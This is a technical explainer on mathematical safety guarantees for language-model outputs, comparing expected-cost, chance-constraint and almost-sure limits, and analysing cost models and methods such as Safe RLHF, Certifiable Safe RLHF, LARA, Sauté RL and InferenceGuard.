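# Almost-sure and high-probability safety guarantees for AI outputs, and the cost models they rest on

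## What the guarantees say: average, high-probability and probability-one limits on cost

A safety guarantee for a language model is a mathematical statement that limits how harmful the model's responses can be. A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, at random from a distribution, so the same question can produce a harmless answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Developers train, filter and test their models to make dangerous answers rare, but they can usually report only how often something went wrong in the tests. Some researchers have tried to prove more than that. They use a cost model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how harmful the response is. The guarantee may limit the average score, the share of responses that score above a set threshold, or the score of every response.

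Most of this mathematics predates today's language models and comes from safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward while its designers keep some measure of danger within a limit. The usual framework there is the constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice that minimises one cost while keeping another within a limit. The vocabulary comes from probability theory, but neighbouring fields use "with high probability" and "almost surely" differently, so two research groups can both write "99%" and mean quite different things.

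### Prompt, response, cost and budget

The prompt is x and the response is y. The model samples y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which gives every response a probability π(y | x). The cost model is a function C(x,y), in many systems a neural network trained on human judgements. The budget d is the highest cost at which a response still counts as safe.

One example will illustrate all the definitions. Suppose the response to a prompt has cost 0 with probability 0.90, cost 5 with probability 0.09 and cost 50 with probability 0.01, and the budget is 10. The prompt might be a question about painkillers, where a sound answer has cost 0, a careless one has cost 5, and one that recommends a lethal dose has cost 50.

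### The definitions

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety limit into a learning problem. In this setting, an agent moves from state to state and the costs of its actions add up. A language model fits this setting if the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and C(x,y) is the total cost over all tokens.

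The expected-cost limit is the most common. It requires E[C(x,y)] ≤ τ, where E is the average over responses and τ is a threshold. It is popular partly because average reward and average cost have the same mathematical form, so an algorithm can weight the cost, combine it with the reward and optimise the result with ordinary tools. In the example, the mean cost is 0 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.09 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.95, far below 10.

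A chance constraint requires P(C(x,y) ≤ d) ≥ 1−δ. The survey defines this limit slightly differently, as a cap on the probability that the agent ever enters one of a set of unsafe states. Its definition becomes the one here if every finished response with a cost above d is treated as an unsafe state. An almost-sure guarantee sets δ to zero, which gives P(C(x,y) ≤ d) = 1. A sure guarantee requires C(x,y) ≤ d for every response y that the system can return, without reference to probability.

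| Guarantee | Formula | Costs 0, 5 and 50, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit, τ = 10 | E[C] ≤ 10 | Holds: the mean is 0.95 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.01 | P(C ≤ 10) ≥ 0.99 | Holds, with nothing to spare |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.001 | P(C ≤ 10) ≥ 0.999 | Fails: the probability is 0.99 |
| Almost-sure guarantee | P(C ≤ 10) = 1 | Fails |
| Sure guarantee | C ≤ 10 for every possible response | Fails: a response of cost 50 is possible |

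The mean depends on the size of every cost, while the chance constraint depends only on how often costs overshoot the limit. If the worst answer had a cost of 5,000 instead of 50, the mean would rise to 50.45 and exceed its limit, but the chance constraint would be unaffected. Neither is better in general. An average suits harms that accumulate, such as mild rudeness across a million conversations, but is poorly suited to catastrophes. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Mars rovers, where a single violation may end the mission, so keeping to a limit on average is of little use to the engineers.

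Almost-sure limits can apply to the total cost (cumulative) or to the cost of each action (step-by-step). The survey contains a proof that the cumulative form reduces to the step-by-step form. The remaining budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each token. The total stays within d exactly when no token costs more than the budget remaining when it arrives. With a budget of 10, tokens of cost 4 and 5 leave 1, so a next token of cost 2 breaks the limit. Costs must be nonnegative, because a later token with a negative cost could bring the total back within d after an overshoot.

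A system optimised to stay within a limit with probability one can still break it. A 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues compared Sauté RL, an algorithm for almost-sure limits, with two algorithms that use expected-cost limits and one that ignores safety, all on simulated robots. Sauté RL was by far the safest of these four but still broke the limit in some episodes. The paper's own method, which is allowed to halt the robot whenever it can find no action that is safe enough, stayed within the limit throughout but earned less reward than the others once training had settled.

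### Which guarantee implies which

A sure guarantee implies an almost-sure one, which implies the chance constraint for every δ. An almost-sure guarantee also implies E[C] ≤ d, because a cost that is at most d with probability one has an average of at most d.

A chance constraint alone does not limit the mean cost, because the rare responses above the budget d can have any cost. If no response can have a cost above M, then E[C] ≤ (1−δ)d + δM. For d = 10, δ = 0.01 and M = 50, this bound is 10.4. A model reaches it when 99% of its responses have cost 10 and the rest have cost 50, so a model can meet the chance constraint at 99% and still have a mean cost above the budget.

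Going from the mean to a chance constraint takes Markov's inequality. For costs that are never negative, and any a > 0,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

To prove the bound, we replace every cost of at least a with a, and every smaller cost with 0. No cost has gone up, so the new mean, a × P(C ≥ a), is at most the old mean. In the example, P(C > 10) ≤ 0.95/10 = 0.095. An engineer who knows only the mean can therefore claim a chance constraint with δ = 0.095, though the true failure probability is 0.01. To get δ = 0.001 at budget 10 from this bound, the mean would have to fall to 0.01, and only a mean of zero gives δ = 0.

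Wachi, Shen and Sui use a similar bound. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the expected number can replace a chance constraint, which is hard to optimise directly. The replacement is stricter. For example, a system that takes ten unsafe steps in a row with probability 0.005, and otherwise none, meets the chance constraint at δ = 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, which exceeds a limit of 0.01.

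If costs can be negative, a limit on expected cost doesn't limit how often responses go over the budget. Suppose the threshold and the budget are both 0, and a model's responses cost +1 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01. The mean is exactly 0, so the expected-cost limit holds, but 99% of responses are over the budget. Learned cost models often return negative scores for harmless text.

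### Probability one and probability approaching one

A probability of one is a fixed number, whereas a probability approaching one describes a sequence that gets arbitrarily close to one as some quantity n grows. The probability may still be below one at every n. For example, if the chance of a safe response is 1 − 1/n, it is 0.999 at n = 1,000 and never reaches 1.

Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, illustrate the gap with two robots that must get through a guarded door. In each round each robot either crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. If both cross at once they collide in the doorway and break, which ends the game. A robot that crosses alone gets through if the guard is scanning the other one; if not, the guard catches it and the team tries again. When the robots share a coin, they can toss it to choose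 which one crosses. They never collide, each round succeeds half the time, and sooner or later they get through with probability exactly one. Without a shared coin, let each robot cross with probability ε in each round, independently of the other. Whatever the guard does, a round succeeds with probability ε(1−ε) and ends in a collision with probability ε², so the chance of eventual success is

ε(1−ε) / (ε(1−ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

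The team can reach 99.9% by setting ε = 0.001, or 99.9999% with a smaller ε and a longer wait. It cannot reach 100%, because nobody ever crosses when ε = 0. This situation is called limit-sure rather than almost-sure.

Brice and colleagues also prove that the two notions coincide when the aim is to stay within a set of safe states for ever. This result does not extend to language models that sample in the standard way. The robots in the proof can give an action probability zero, but these models cannot, for reasons explained below, so they can approach perfect safety but not reach it.

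An almost-sure guarantee holds with probability one, which is different from holding with probability approaching one, but work on language models sometimes mixes the two. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), by Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, introduces a system called InferenceGuard, and its abstract describes safe responses "almost surely, i.e., with probability approaching one".

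### Two meanings of "with high probability"

*Probability asymptotics* (Janson, 2011), a set of notes on notation, defines "with high probability" for an event that depends on n to mean that its probability tends to one as n goes to infinity. Janson observes that researchers in probabilistic combinatorics had commonly written "almost surely" for the same thing, and argues that they should keep that phrase for events with probability equal to one.

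Usage varies even among people who mean a limit. Lecture notes from USC Dornsife (2023) rank the terms from strongest to weakest, and credit the ranking to the mathematician Terence Tao. "Surely" and "almost surely" are at the top. Next is "with overwhelming probability", where the chance of failure shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, then "with high probability", where it is at most C/n^c for some positive constants C and c, and then "asymptotically almost surely". Janson treats "asymptotically almost surely" as a synonym for "with high probability", but in Tao's ranking it is weaker.

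Computer scientists mostly use one of these limit senses when they analyse algorithms. In learning theory, "with high probability" usually means that the claim holds with probability at least 1−δ, for a δ that the user picks in advance, such as 0.05. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. Its method, HC-RLHF, takes δ as an input and bounds the probability of returning an unsafe model by δ. Some machine-learning theory uses the limit sense instead. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025), for example, defines the phrase using a failure probability that shrinks as a large inverse power of the problem's size. This definition simplifies proofs because polynomially many such events still hold together with high probability, without a separate δ to track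 for each.

The difference is large for anyone deploying a system. A deployed model has one size and one set of data, so a statement about n going to infinity gives no numerical guarantee until the constants are known. At n = 1,000, a bound of 1 − C/n is 0.999 if C is 1, but 0 if C is 1,000. A fixed 1−δ at least gives a specific probability.

### Why "almost surely" means "always" for a finite set of outputs

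In continuous problems "almost surely" leaves room for exceptions. A dart with an infinitely fine point, thrown at random at a square, lands exactly on the diagonal with probability zero, and yet the diagonal is there to be hit. Language models with a length limit have no such exceptions. If the vocabulary has k tokens and a response has at most L of them, there are at most 1 + k + k² + … + k^L possible responses, a huge but finite number. For a given prompt, the probability of exceeding the budget is a sum over them:

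P(C > d) = sum of π(y | x) over all y with C(x,y) > d.

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. An almost-sure guarantee therefore means that every response of positive probability is within the budget. Janson makes the same point about discrete random variables in general, noting that "almost surely" and "surely" are equivalent when each possible value has positive probability.

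*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) treats models that may never stop, so some probability goes to infinite strings. Each of these uncountably many strings can have probability zero even though together they have positive probability, like the points of the square. A maximum length avoids this problem by ruling out infinite strings.

Next comes the obstacle for ordinary models. At each step the network computes a score z for every token, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities: token k gets exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero. As *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) points out, softmax thus leaves some probability, however small, on every word in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is a product of such numbers, so it is positive too, and *Language Models over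 Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) draws the same conclusion for every string of tokens. (Computer arithmetic may round the tiniest values down to zero, but that is an accident of precision and has nothing to do with harm.)

An unmodified softmax model cannot be almost surely safe if even one string within the length limit exceeds the budget, because training can lower that string's probability but cannot bring it to zero.

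How much this difference matters depends on the probability of going over the budget. If each token in a harmful 20-token string has probability one in a million given the tokens before it, the model produces the string with probability 10^−120. If that is the only string over the budget, the almost-sure guarantee fails, but the chance constraint holds even at δ = 10^−100. No user will ever see the difference. It does matter in the three-cost example, where the failure occurs once in a hundred responses.

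To reach probability one, designers have to change how the system produces its output. Two popular sampling methods, top-k and nucleus sampling, set the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero, but a harmful continuation to which the model assigns high probability can still occur. A filter can cut by cost instead. Suppose it computes C(x,y) for each finished response and replaces any response that scores above 10 with a refusal of cost 0. In the example, cost 0 now has probability 0.91 and cost 5 has probability 0.09. The mean is 0.45, and both the almost-sure and the sure guarantees hold. This single comparison raises the guarantee from 99% to 100%, but the guarantee is only about C. If C gives the lethal dose a score of 5, the filter lets it through and the guarantee still holds.

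### What is random

The meaning of "99% safe" depends on which source of randomness the probability covers. There are at least four: the response, the prompt, the calibration data (labelled examples that developers hold back from training to set a threshold or test a finished system) and the training run.

If only the response is random, the 99% guarantee applies to one fixed prompt. Anyone who sends that prompt has a 1% chance of a response that exceeds the budget, and sending it again draws a new response with the same chance.

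If the prompt is random as well as the output, the 99% is an average over prompts, weighted by how common each one is. Every prompt might fail 1% of the time, or 99 prompts in 100 might never fail while the remaining one always fails. In the second case, anyone who sends that one prompt gets a harmful answer every time, and an attacker will look for it and find it. A probability-one guarantee over random prompts has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover prompts to which the assumed distribution gives probability zero, and these may well include an attacker's string of odd characters.

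*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of this averaged kind, requiring the expected loss over random prompts and random actions to be at most a tolerance α. When the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its mean is the probability of a violation, so the expected-loss limit is the same as the chance constraint. Calibration data from an older, safe system determine how far the new system may depart from it. Different calibration data would produce a different new system, and the guarantee averages over that variation too. With α = 1%, one calibration set may yield a system that fails 0.5% of the time and another a system that fails 2% of the time, provided the average over all possible calibration sets is at most 1%.

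In HC-RLHF, the 99% applies to repeated runs of the training algorithm. The guarantee is Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−δ, where D is the random data, alg(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, and g is the model's mean cost minus a threshold. At δ = 0.01, at least 99 in 100 repetitions with fresh data would return either a model whose mean cost is within the threshold or no model at all. The guarantee does not cover single responses. With a threshold of 1, the three-cost model would be acceptable because its mean cost is 0.95, even though it recommends a lethal dose in one of every hundred answers.

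Training also adds randomness, through the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose 99 training runs in 100 give a model that never exceeds the budget and the other gives one that always does. The developer ships one model, so the budget holds for all its users or for none of them. The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues has a related structure, in which the uncertainty is about the cost function. With probability at least 1−δ, their estimate of that function is within a known margin of the truth for all situations and actions at once. The actions they allow are safe if the estimate is within that margin, but a whole series of them may be unsafe if it is not.

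Some guarantees have two levels, for example 95% confidence over the calibration data that at least 99% of responses are within the budget. The 95% applies to the draw of calibration data and the 99% to the responses, so a single figure can't replace both. Before the calibration data are drawn, the probability that a single new response will be within the budget is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%.

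### What zero failures in a test can show

Without a proof, the evidence for safety is a test, and the best result of a test is no failures. Suppose each response exceeds the budget with unknown probability p, and a tester draws m independent responses. The chance of seeing no failure is (1−p)^m. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1−p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m.

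If the failure probability p were above about 0.3%, more than 95% of tests with 1,000 responses would produce at least one failure, so a test of that size with no failures supports an upper limit of about 0.3%. To support δ = 0.01, a tester needs 299 responses without a failure. For δ = 0.001 the number is nearly 3,000, and for one in a million it is about three million. No finite number of responses m brings the limit to zero, so a score of 100% on a test set is never by itself evidence of an almost-sure guarantee.

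A dangerous model can easily pass a small test. The model in the example, which gives lethal answers 1% of the time, has a 0.99^100 chance, or about 37%, of getting through 100 trials without a failure. The tester would then correctly conclude that the rate of lethal answers is at most 3%, but that still allows for an average of up to three lethal answers in every 100.

The trials must also be independent and vary in whatever the guarantee treats as random. Suppose a tester collects a hundred responses to each of ten prompts. If some prompts always fail and the rest never do, those thousand responses amount to only ten trials, and the upper limit on the share of bad prompts is 26%.

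## Safe RLHF: a learned cost model and a limit on average harm

In the painkiller example, the costs were given. Many real systems get them from a cost model, a kind of neural network that Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Safe RLHF* (2023). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which responses they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score highly under the reward model.

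A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a full answer to "how to become a serial killer" is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Safe RLHF trains separate models for the two, a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The experiments used language models with seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but later work still uses the cost model. InferenceGuard, for instance, uses it to search for safe responses.

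### From harm labels to a number

Annotators first labelled each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and animal abuse. This labelling scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human safety judgements. The annotators then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each prompt had three to six responses, giving 3 to 15 pairs per prompt.

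The cost model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Suppose annotators judged response y₁ more harmful than response y₂. The pairwise comparison loss for that pair is

−log σ(C(x,y₁) − C(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the cost of y₁ is 2 higher than the cost of y₂, then σ(2) = 0.88, so the cost model predicts that people would pick y₁ as the more harmful response 88% of the time. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two costs.

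Only the gap matters here. Adding 100 to every cost would leave this loss unchanged, so comparisons can rank responses but cannot say where safety begins. Dai and colleagues therefore add a term for the labels. With s = +1 for a harmful response and s = −1 for a safe one, it is

−log σ(s₁C(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x,y₂)).

This term pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so the sign of the cost marks a response as harmful or safe. Under this term alone, σ(C) is also the modeled probability that an annotator would label the response harmful, which is about 5% at a cost of −3, 50% at 0 and 95% at +3. The ranking term also affects the costs, so these percentages are approximate. A response with a cost just below zero counts as safe, even though the modeled probability that an annotator would label it harmful is nearly 50%.

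### How accurate the cost model is

Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, training a new cost model in each round, and then trained a unified one on data from all three. They report these accuracies on test data:

| Cost model | Picks the more harmful of two responses | Labels a response safe or harmful correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
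| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

Label accuracy fell by 11 points in the second round, when researchers began attacking the language model and adding the prompts that succeeded. The harder prompts probably caused the drop, although other things also changed between rounds.

The unified model's accuracy is 85.83%, so it gets about one label in seven wrong. This figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. If half of the test responses were harmful, the model could have missed anywhere from none to 28% of them. The human judgements are also uncertain, since agreement among annotators on safety was only 66.53%.

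### Training under a limit on the mean

Dai and colleagues start from a strict goal, C(x,y) ≤ 0 for every response that the language model can produce. This amounts to an almost-sure guarantee with a budget of zero. They considered it too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an expected-cost limit:

maximise E[R(x,y)] subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ τ,

where the averages run over prompts as well as responses. The threshold τ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

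They solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price on cost. Training alternates between two steps. The language model first takes a step towards a higher value of E[R] − λE[C]. The price then changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(E[C] − τ),

where α sets the speed. If the mean cost is above the threshold, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the mean is below it, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The first round began with λ = 1 and α = 0.01, so a mean cost 5 units over the threshold would raise the price by about 5% in one step. In practice, a moving average of recent scores stands in for the true mean. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed prices between 0.01 and 100, and none gave as good a balance of helpfulness and harmlessness as the moving one.

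The procedure worked well by the standards of 2023. On a set of evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of the procedure. These rates are better evidence of reduced harm than a fall in average cost, because they do not depend on the cost model's scores. However, they were measured on one set of prompts, and the mathematics of the method does not guarantee them.

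### How harmless responses offset harmful ones

Suppose 95% of a model's responses cost −3 and the other 5% cost +20. The mean is

0.95 × (−3) + 0.05 × 20 = −1.85,

so the model meets a limit of 0 while one response in twenty is harmful. The harmful share could reach 13% before the mean rose to zero. A stricter threshold of −3 would rule this model out, but the model could satisfy it by making its harmless responses score −4.3 instead of −3, with just as many harmful ones as before.

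Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and show that it affects training. They began with a model whose mean cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the mean limit did not make the model safer, because it already met the constraint. They instead replace C with max(C, 0), so that a very harmless response counts as 0 and cannot offset a harmful one. This reduced the number of unsafe responses. In theory, a mean of zero for max(C, 0) is equivalent to an almost-sure guarantee, but an ordinary softmax model cannot reach it if any possible response has C above 0. Peng and colleagues aim for safety on "nearly all" prompts.

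Cost scores also vary widely. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained models with an algorithm that needs less compute, set a limit of 0 on the mean cost, and scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The version they considered best had a cost of −0.58 ± 16.70. If 16.70 is the standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of responses are above zero. The real distribution may well be lopsided, but a mean this close to the limit is a poor guide to how many responses are harmful.

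Safe RLHF therefore gives no probability guarantee about single responses or about the trained model as a whole. Chittepu and colleagues point out in the HC-RLHF paper that Safe RLHF does not bound the chance that training returns a model whose true mean cost is over the threshold.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit on average harm but replace the cost model and the penalty weight that changes during training. They argue that the original cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, the Safe RLHF model gave a harm score of 0.80 to a reply that said nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Their model gave the same reply 0.05. They train their cost model only on safe/unsafe labels, 2,500 of them in the main experiments, and it outputs a probability of harm.

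They also offer a mathematical explanation, which is less convincing. In their toy example, a response labelled safe is repeatedly ranked as less safe than another response with a cost of −0.9, and the ranking term raises the first response's cost to +0.1, which counts as harmful. This requires about twice as many ranking terms as label terms. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each pair adds one ranking term and one label term for each response, so a response has as many label terms as ranking terms. The same calculation then gives a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

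On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the original cost model caught all 534 harmful responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, far below the 85.83% reported in the original paper. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the tests used different versions or cut-offs. The new cost model, trained on the same data for this comparison, wrongly flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 harmful ones.

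In another test, human experts checked 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF language model. The original cost model classified 94 of them as safe, and the experts judged 8 of these unsafe (8.5%). The new one classified 786 as safe, and the experts judged 72 of these unsafe (9.2%). The new model therefore approves far more harmless responses, but a response it approves is about as likely to be harmful as one approved by the original.

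For the language model, the new training objective is

E[R] − λ max(E[C] − τ, 0),

with a fixed λ. The penalty applies only when the mean cost is above the threshold. "Certifiable" refers to a theorem about this objective: if rewards are at most R_max in size and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best possible model has a mean cost of at most τ + ε. The proof is short. A model that exceeded τ + ε would score less than R_max − λε, which is at most zero, while a model that meets the limit would score at least zero and so beat it. The last step assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can go down to −R_max, λ has to be twice as large.

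The theorem covers only the exact optimum of the training problem, and there is no proof that ordinary training reaches it. The slack ε can also be large. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a penalty of λ = 30 gives ε = 0.33 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. In the experiments, that penalty already made many answers noticeably less helpful. The limit also applies only to the mean cost. With a threshold of 0.5, the score that separates safe from unsafe, half of the responses could have a cost of 1 if the other half had a cost of 0.

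A second result in the paper applies to individual responses rather than to an average. The system draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest value of R − λ max(C − τ, 0). If at least one candidate is within the threshold and λ is large enough, the returned response has a cost C of at most τ + ε. If every candidate is over the threshold, the system may return a harmful one. Pandit and colleagues tested this with ten candidates on 80 prompts. A human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the Safe RLHF models generated and scored the candidates.

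The new cost model and training objective work best together. On prompts from the team's own collection, human evaluators judged 64.0% of responses safe with the original versions of both. Changing only the objective raised this to 70.3%, changing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%, and changing both raised it to 93.6%.

### Applying the limit during decoding

Retraining a language model for each new safety limit takes a lot of compute. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model frozen and apply the penalty weight λ while it generates text. In the main version of their method, LARA, the system draws 20 responses and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

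The problem is to find the right λ. In theory, the best way to meet a mean limit while staying close to the original model π is to sample from

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp((R(x,y) − λC(x,y))/β),

where β controls how far the system may drift. Raising λ never raises the mean cost of this distribution, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. LARA runs the search on 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. As with softmax, any harmful response that was possible under π remains possible under π_λ.

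Choosing the best of 20 responses is a practical way to approximate sampling from π_λ. Chittepu and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, at thresholds from −2 to −5. The mean cost was below every threshold except −5, where no value of λ was enough. Because the model is frozen, the method can only choose among responses the model already produces, which limits how far it can lower the mean cost. The researchers also used LARA to steer generation token by token, but they describe that version as a heuristic with no exact guarantee.

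LARA has a theorem guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the estimated λ is within a stated distance of the ideal λ. The theorem does not guarantee that a share 1−δ of responses will be safe.

The main experiments set the threshold at −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, another small model, because Qwen's responses started with higher costs. If zero separates safe from harmful, a system can meet the +0.8 limit even when its average cost is on the harmful side. However, the paper describes only pairwise training for its cost models. If the training loss had no term for safe/harmful labels, zero has no special meaning, and we can't tell from either threshold how safe the responses are.

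In the Llama comparison on 1,024 prompts, Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, whether the judge was the original team's unified cost model or GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-20 responses hardly changed whether λ was zero, the calibrated value or much higher. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73), as if it were scoring overall quality. It is also possible that lowering the cost score removed little harm that a different judge would recognise.

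## InferenceGuard: a probability-one theorem and measured safety rates of 91% and 100%

Like LARA, InferenceGuard leaves the language model frozen and searches among the responses it can produce. But it has a stricter goal, which is to keep the total cost of each response within a budget with probability one, not just on average. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) originally developed the method for simulated robots in *Sauté RL*.

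"Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be good enough. Their experiments also show that a robot trained under an average limit can learn to be careful from some starting positions and reckless from others, while the average stays below the threshold.

### Tracking the remaining budget

Sauté RL gives the robot one extra number, a tracker z of the remaining safety budget. It starts at the full budget d. After an action with safety cost c, it becomes

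z' = (z − c)/γ.

Here γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later costs count for less. If γ = 1, the tracker is the remaining budget. If γ = 0.5, an action of cost 4 moves the tracker from 10 to 12, because six units remain and the next step's costs count only half, so six units can cover a cost of 12.

Applying the update t times gives

γ^t z_t = d − (c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(t−1) c_(t−1)),

so the tracker is negative exactly when the discounted total so far is above d. Sootla and colleagues set this discount factor to 1 in all their own experiments with the method.

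The robot needs the tracker because the best action often depends on how much budget is left. It can take a shortcut past a hazard when plenty is left, but has to go around when the budget is nearly spent. When Sootla and colleagues hid the tracker from a robot balancing a double pendulum, the robot left much of its budget unused and did the task much worse. The tracker also lets one robot work with many budgets, since a new budget changes only the tracker's starting value.

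The other half of the method is a penalty. A robot in this framework tries to minimise a task cost, which is low when it does its job well. This cost is unchanged while z is at least zero, but becomes infinite once z is negative. Because the safety limit is part of the task cost, any standard learning algorithm can work on the problem without a separate constraint or a Lagrange multiplier.

### Why the best policy is safe with probability one

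A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, possibly at random. For a language model, it is the distribution from which the model samples the next token. The main theorem in *Sauté RL* concerns the policy with the lowest expected penalised cost. If that cost is finite, the policy stays within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so has a lower expected task cost.

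To prove the safety half, let p be the probability that the policy exceeds the budget at some step. Whenever it does, the penalised cost is infinite. Otherwise the cost is at least zero, because task costs are nonnegative. So if p were positive, the expected cost would be infinite. The expected cost is finite, so p = 0.

For the other half, any policy that stays within the budget with probability one incurs the penalty with probability zero, so its expected penalised cost equals its expected task cost. This is also true of the best policy, which has the lowest expected penalised cost of all. It therefore has the lowest expected task cost among the policies that stay within the budget with probability one.

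The theorem reaches probability one by making the penalty for a violation infinite, so a policy that violates the budget once in a trillion attempts has the same expected cost as one that violates it every time. It assumes that a policy with finite cost exists. If every available policy has some chance of going over the budget, they all have infinite cost, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

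### What a finite penalty can guarantee

Software cannot learn much from infinite costs, so in practice the penalty is a large number n. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the lowest achievable cost rises towards its value under an infinite penalty. They also warn that in some settings the best policy for a large n may poorly approximate an almost surely safe one.

For example, suppose a robot can take a safe route with a task cost of 50, or a short cut with a task cost of 0 that takes it over its safety budget 1% of the time. If the penalty for going over budget is n, the short cut has an expected penalised cost of 0.01n. With n = 1,000 that is 10, so the best policy takes the short cut, even though the penalty is 20 times the cost of the safe route. The safe route becomes the best policy only when n exceeds 5,000, and a short cut with a smaller risk would need a larger n.

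Language models are easier because only the choice of tokens is random. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Suppose a finished response has its ordinary task cost if it is within the budget and a cost of n if it is not, and some safe response to the prompt has task cost a, with n > a. If a policy gives unsafe responses a total probability of p > 0, moving that probability to the safe response lowers the expected cost by p(n − a), so the policy is not optimal. An exactly optimal policy therefore never returns a response that is over the budget. For example, if the safe response costs 8, a penalty of 9 is enough.

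This optimum gives every unsafe string a probability of exactly zero. Unlike an ordinary softmax model, a program that compares finished responses and returns the best one can achieve this.

The guarantee is weaker if we know only that a policy's expected penalised cost is at most V. Each violation costs at least n and nothing costs less than zero, so np ≤ V, which gives

p ≤ V/n.

This is Markov's inequality again. With V = 8 and n = 1,000, the policy exceeds the budget at most 0.8% of the time. Raising n to a million would lower the bound to 0.0008%, but only if V stayed at 8. A policy that exceeds the budget 9% of the time has an expected cost of at least 0.09n, so its bound is at least 9% for every n.

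Very large penalties can also make learning harder. When Sootla and colleagues raised n from 0 to 100 on the double pendulum, fewer runs had unusually high safety costs, but some such runs reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute the reappearance to numerical problems, since the task costs lay between 0 and 1, and they note that the differences were small.

On a simpler pendulum task, every test run of the Sauté versions of three learning algorithms stayed within the budget, while some runs of methods that enforce the budget only on average exceeded it. Sootla and colleagues describe the results as safety with probability one. But they tested each policy on 100 runs, and 100 runs without a failure show only that the policy's failure rate is probably below about 3%. In a harder environment, where wheeled robots had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal, a few runs went over the budget.

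### How InferenceGuard searches for a response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applied the tracker to text, treating each token as an action. A reward model rates the finished response for helpfulness, and the task cost is the negative of that rating. The safety costs come from the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained for Safe RLHF.

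A partial response may look harmless and still become unsafe by the end. Ji and colleagues therefore train a critic, a network that predicts the expected task cost and the probability that the response will finish within the budget. Its input is the language model's internal activations, not the text, and it has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth of the language model's size.

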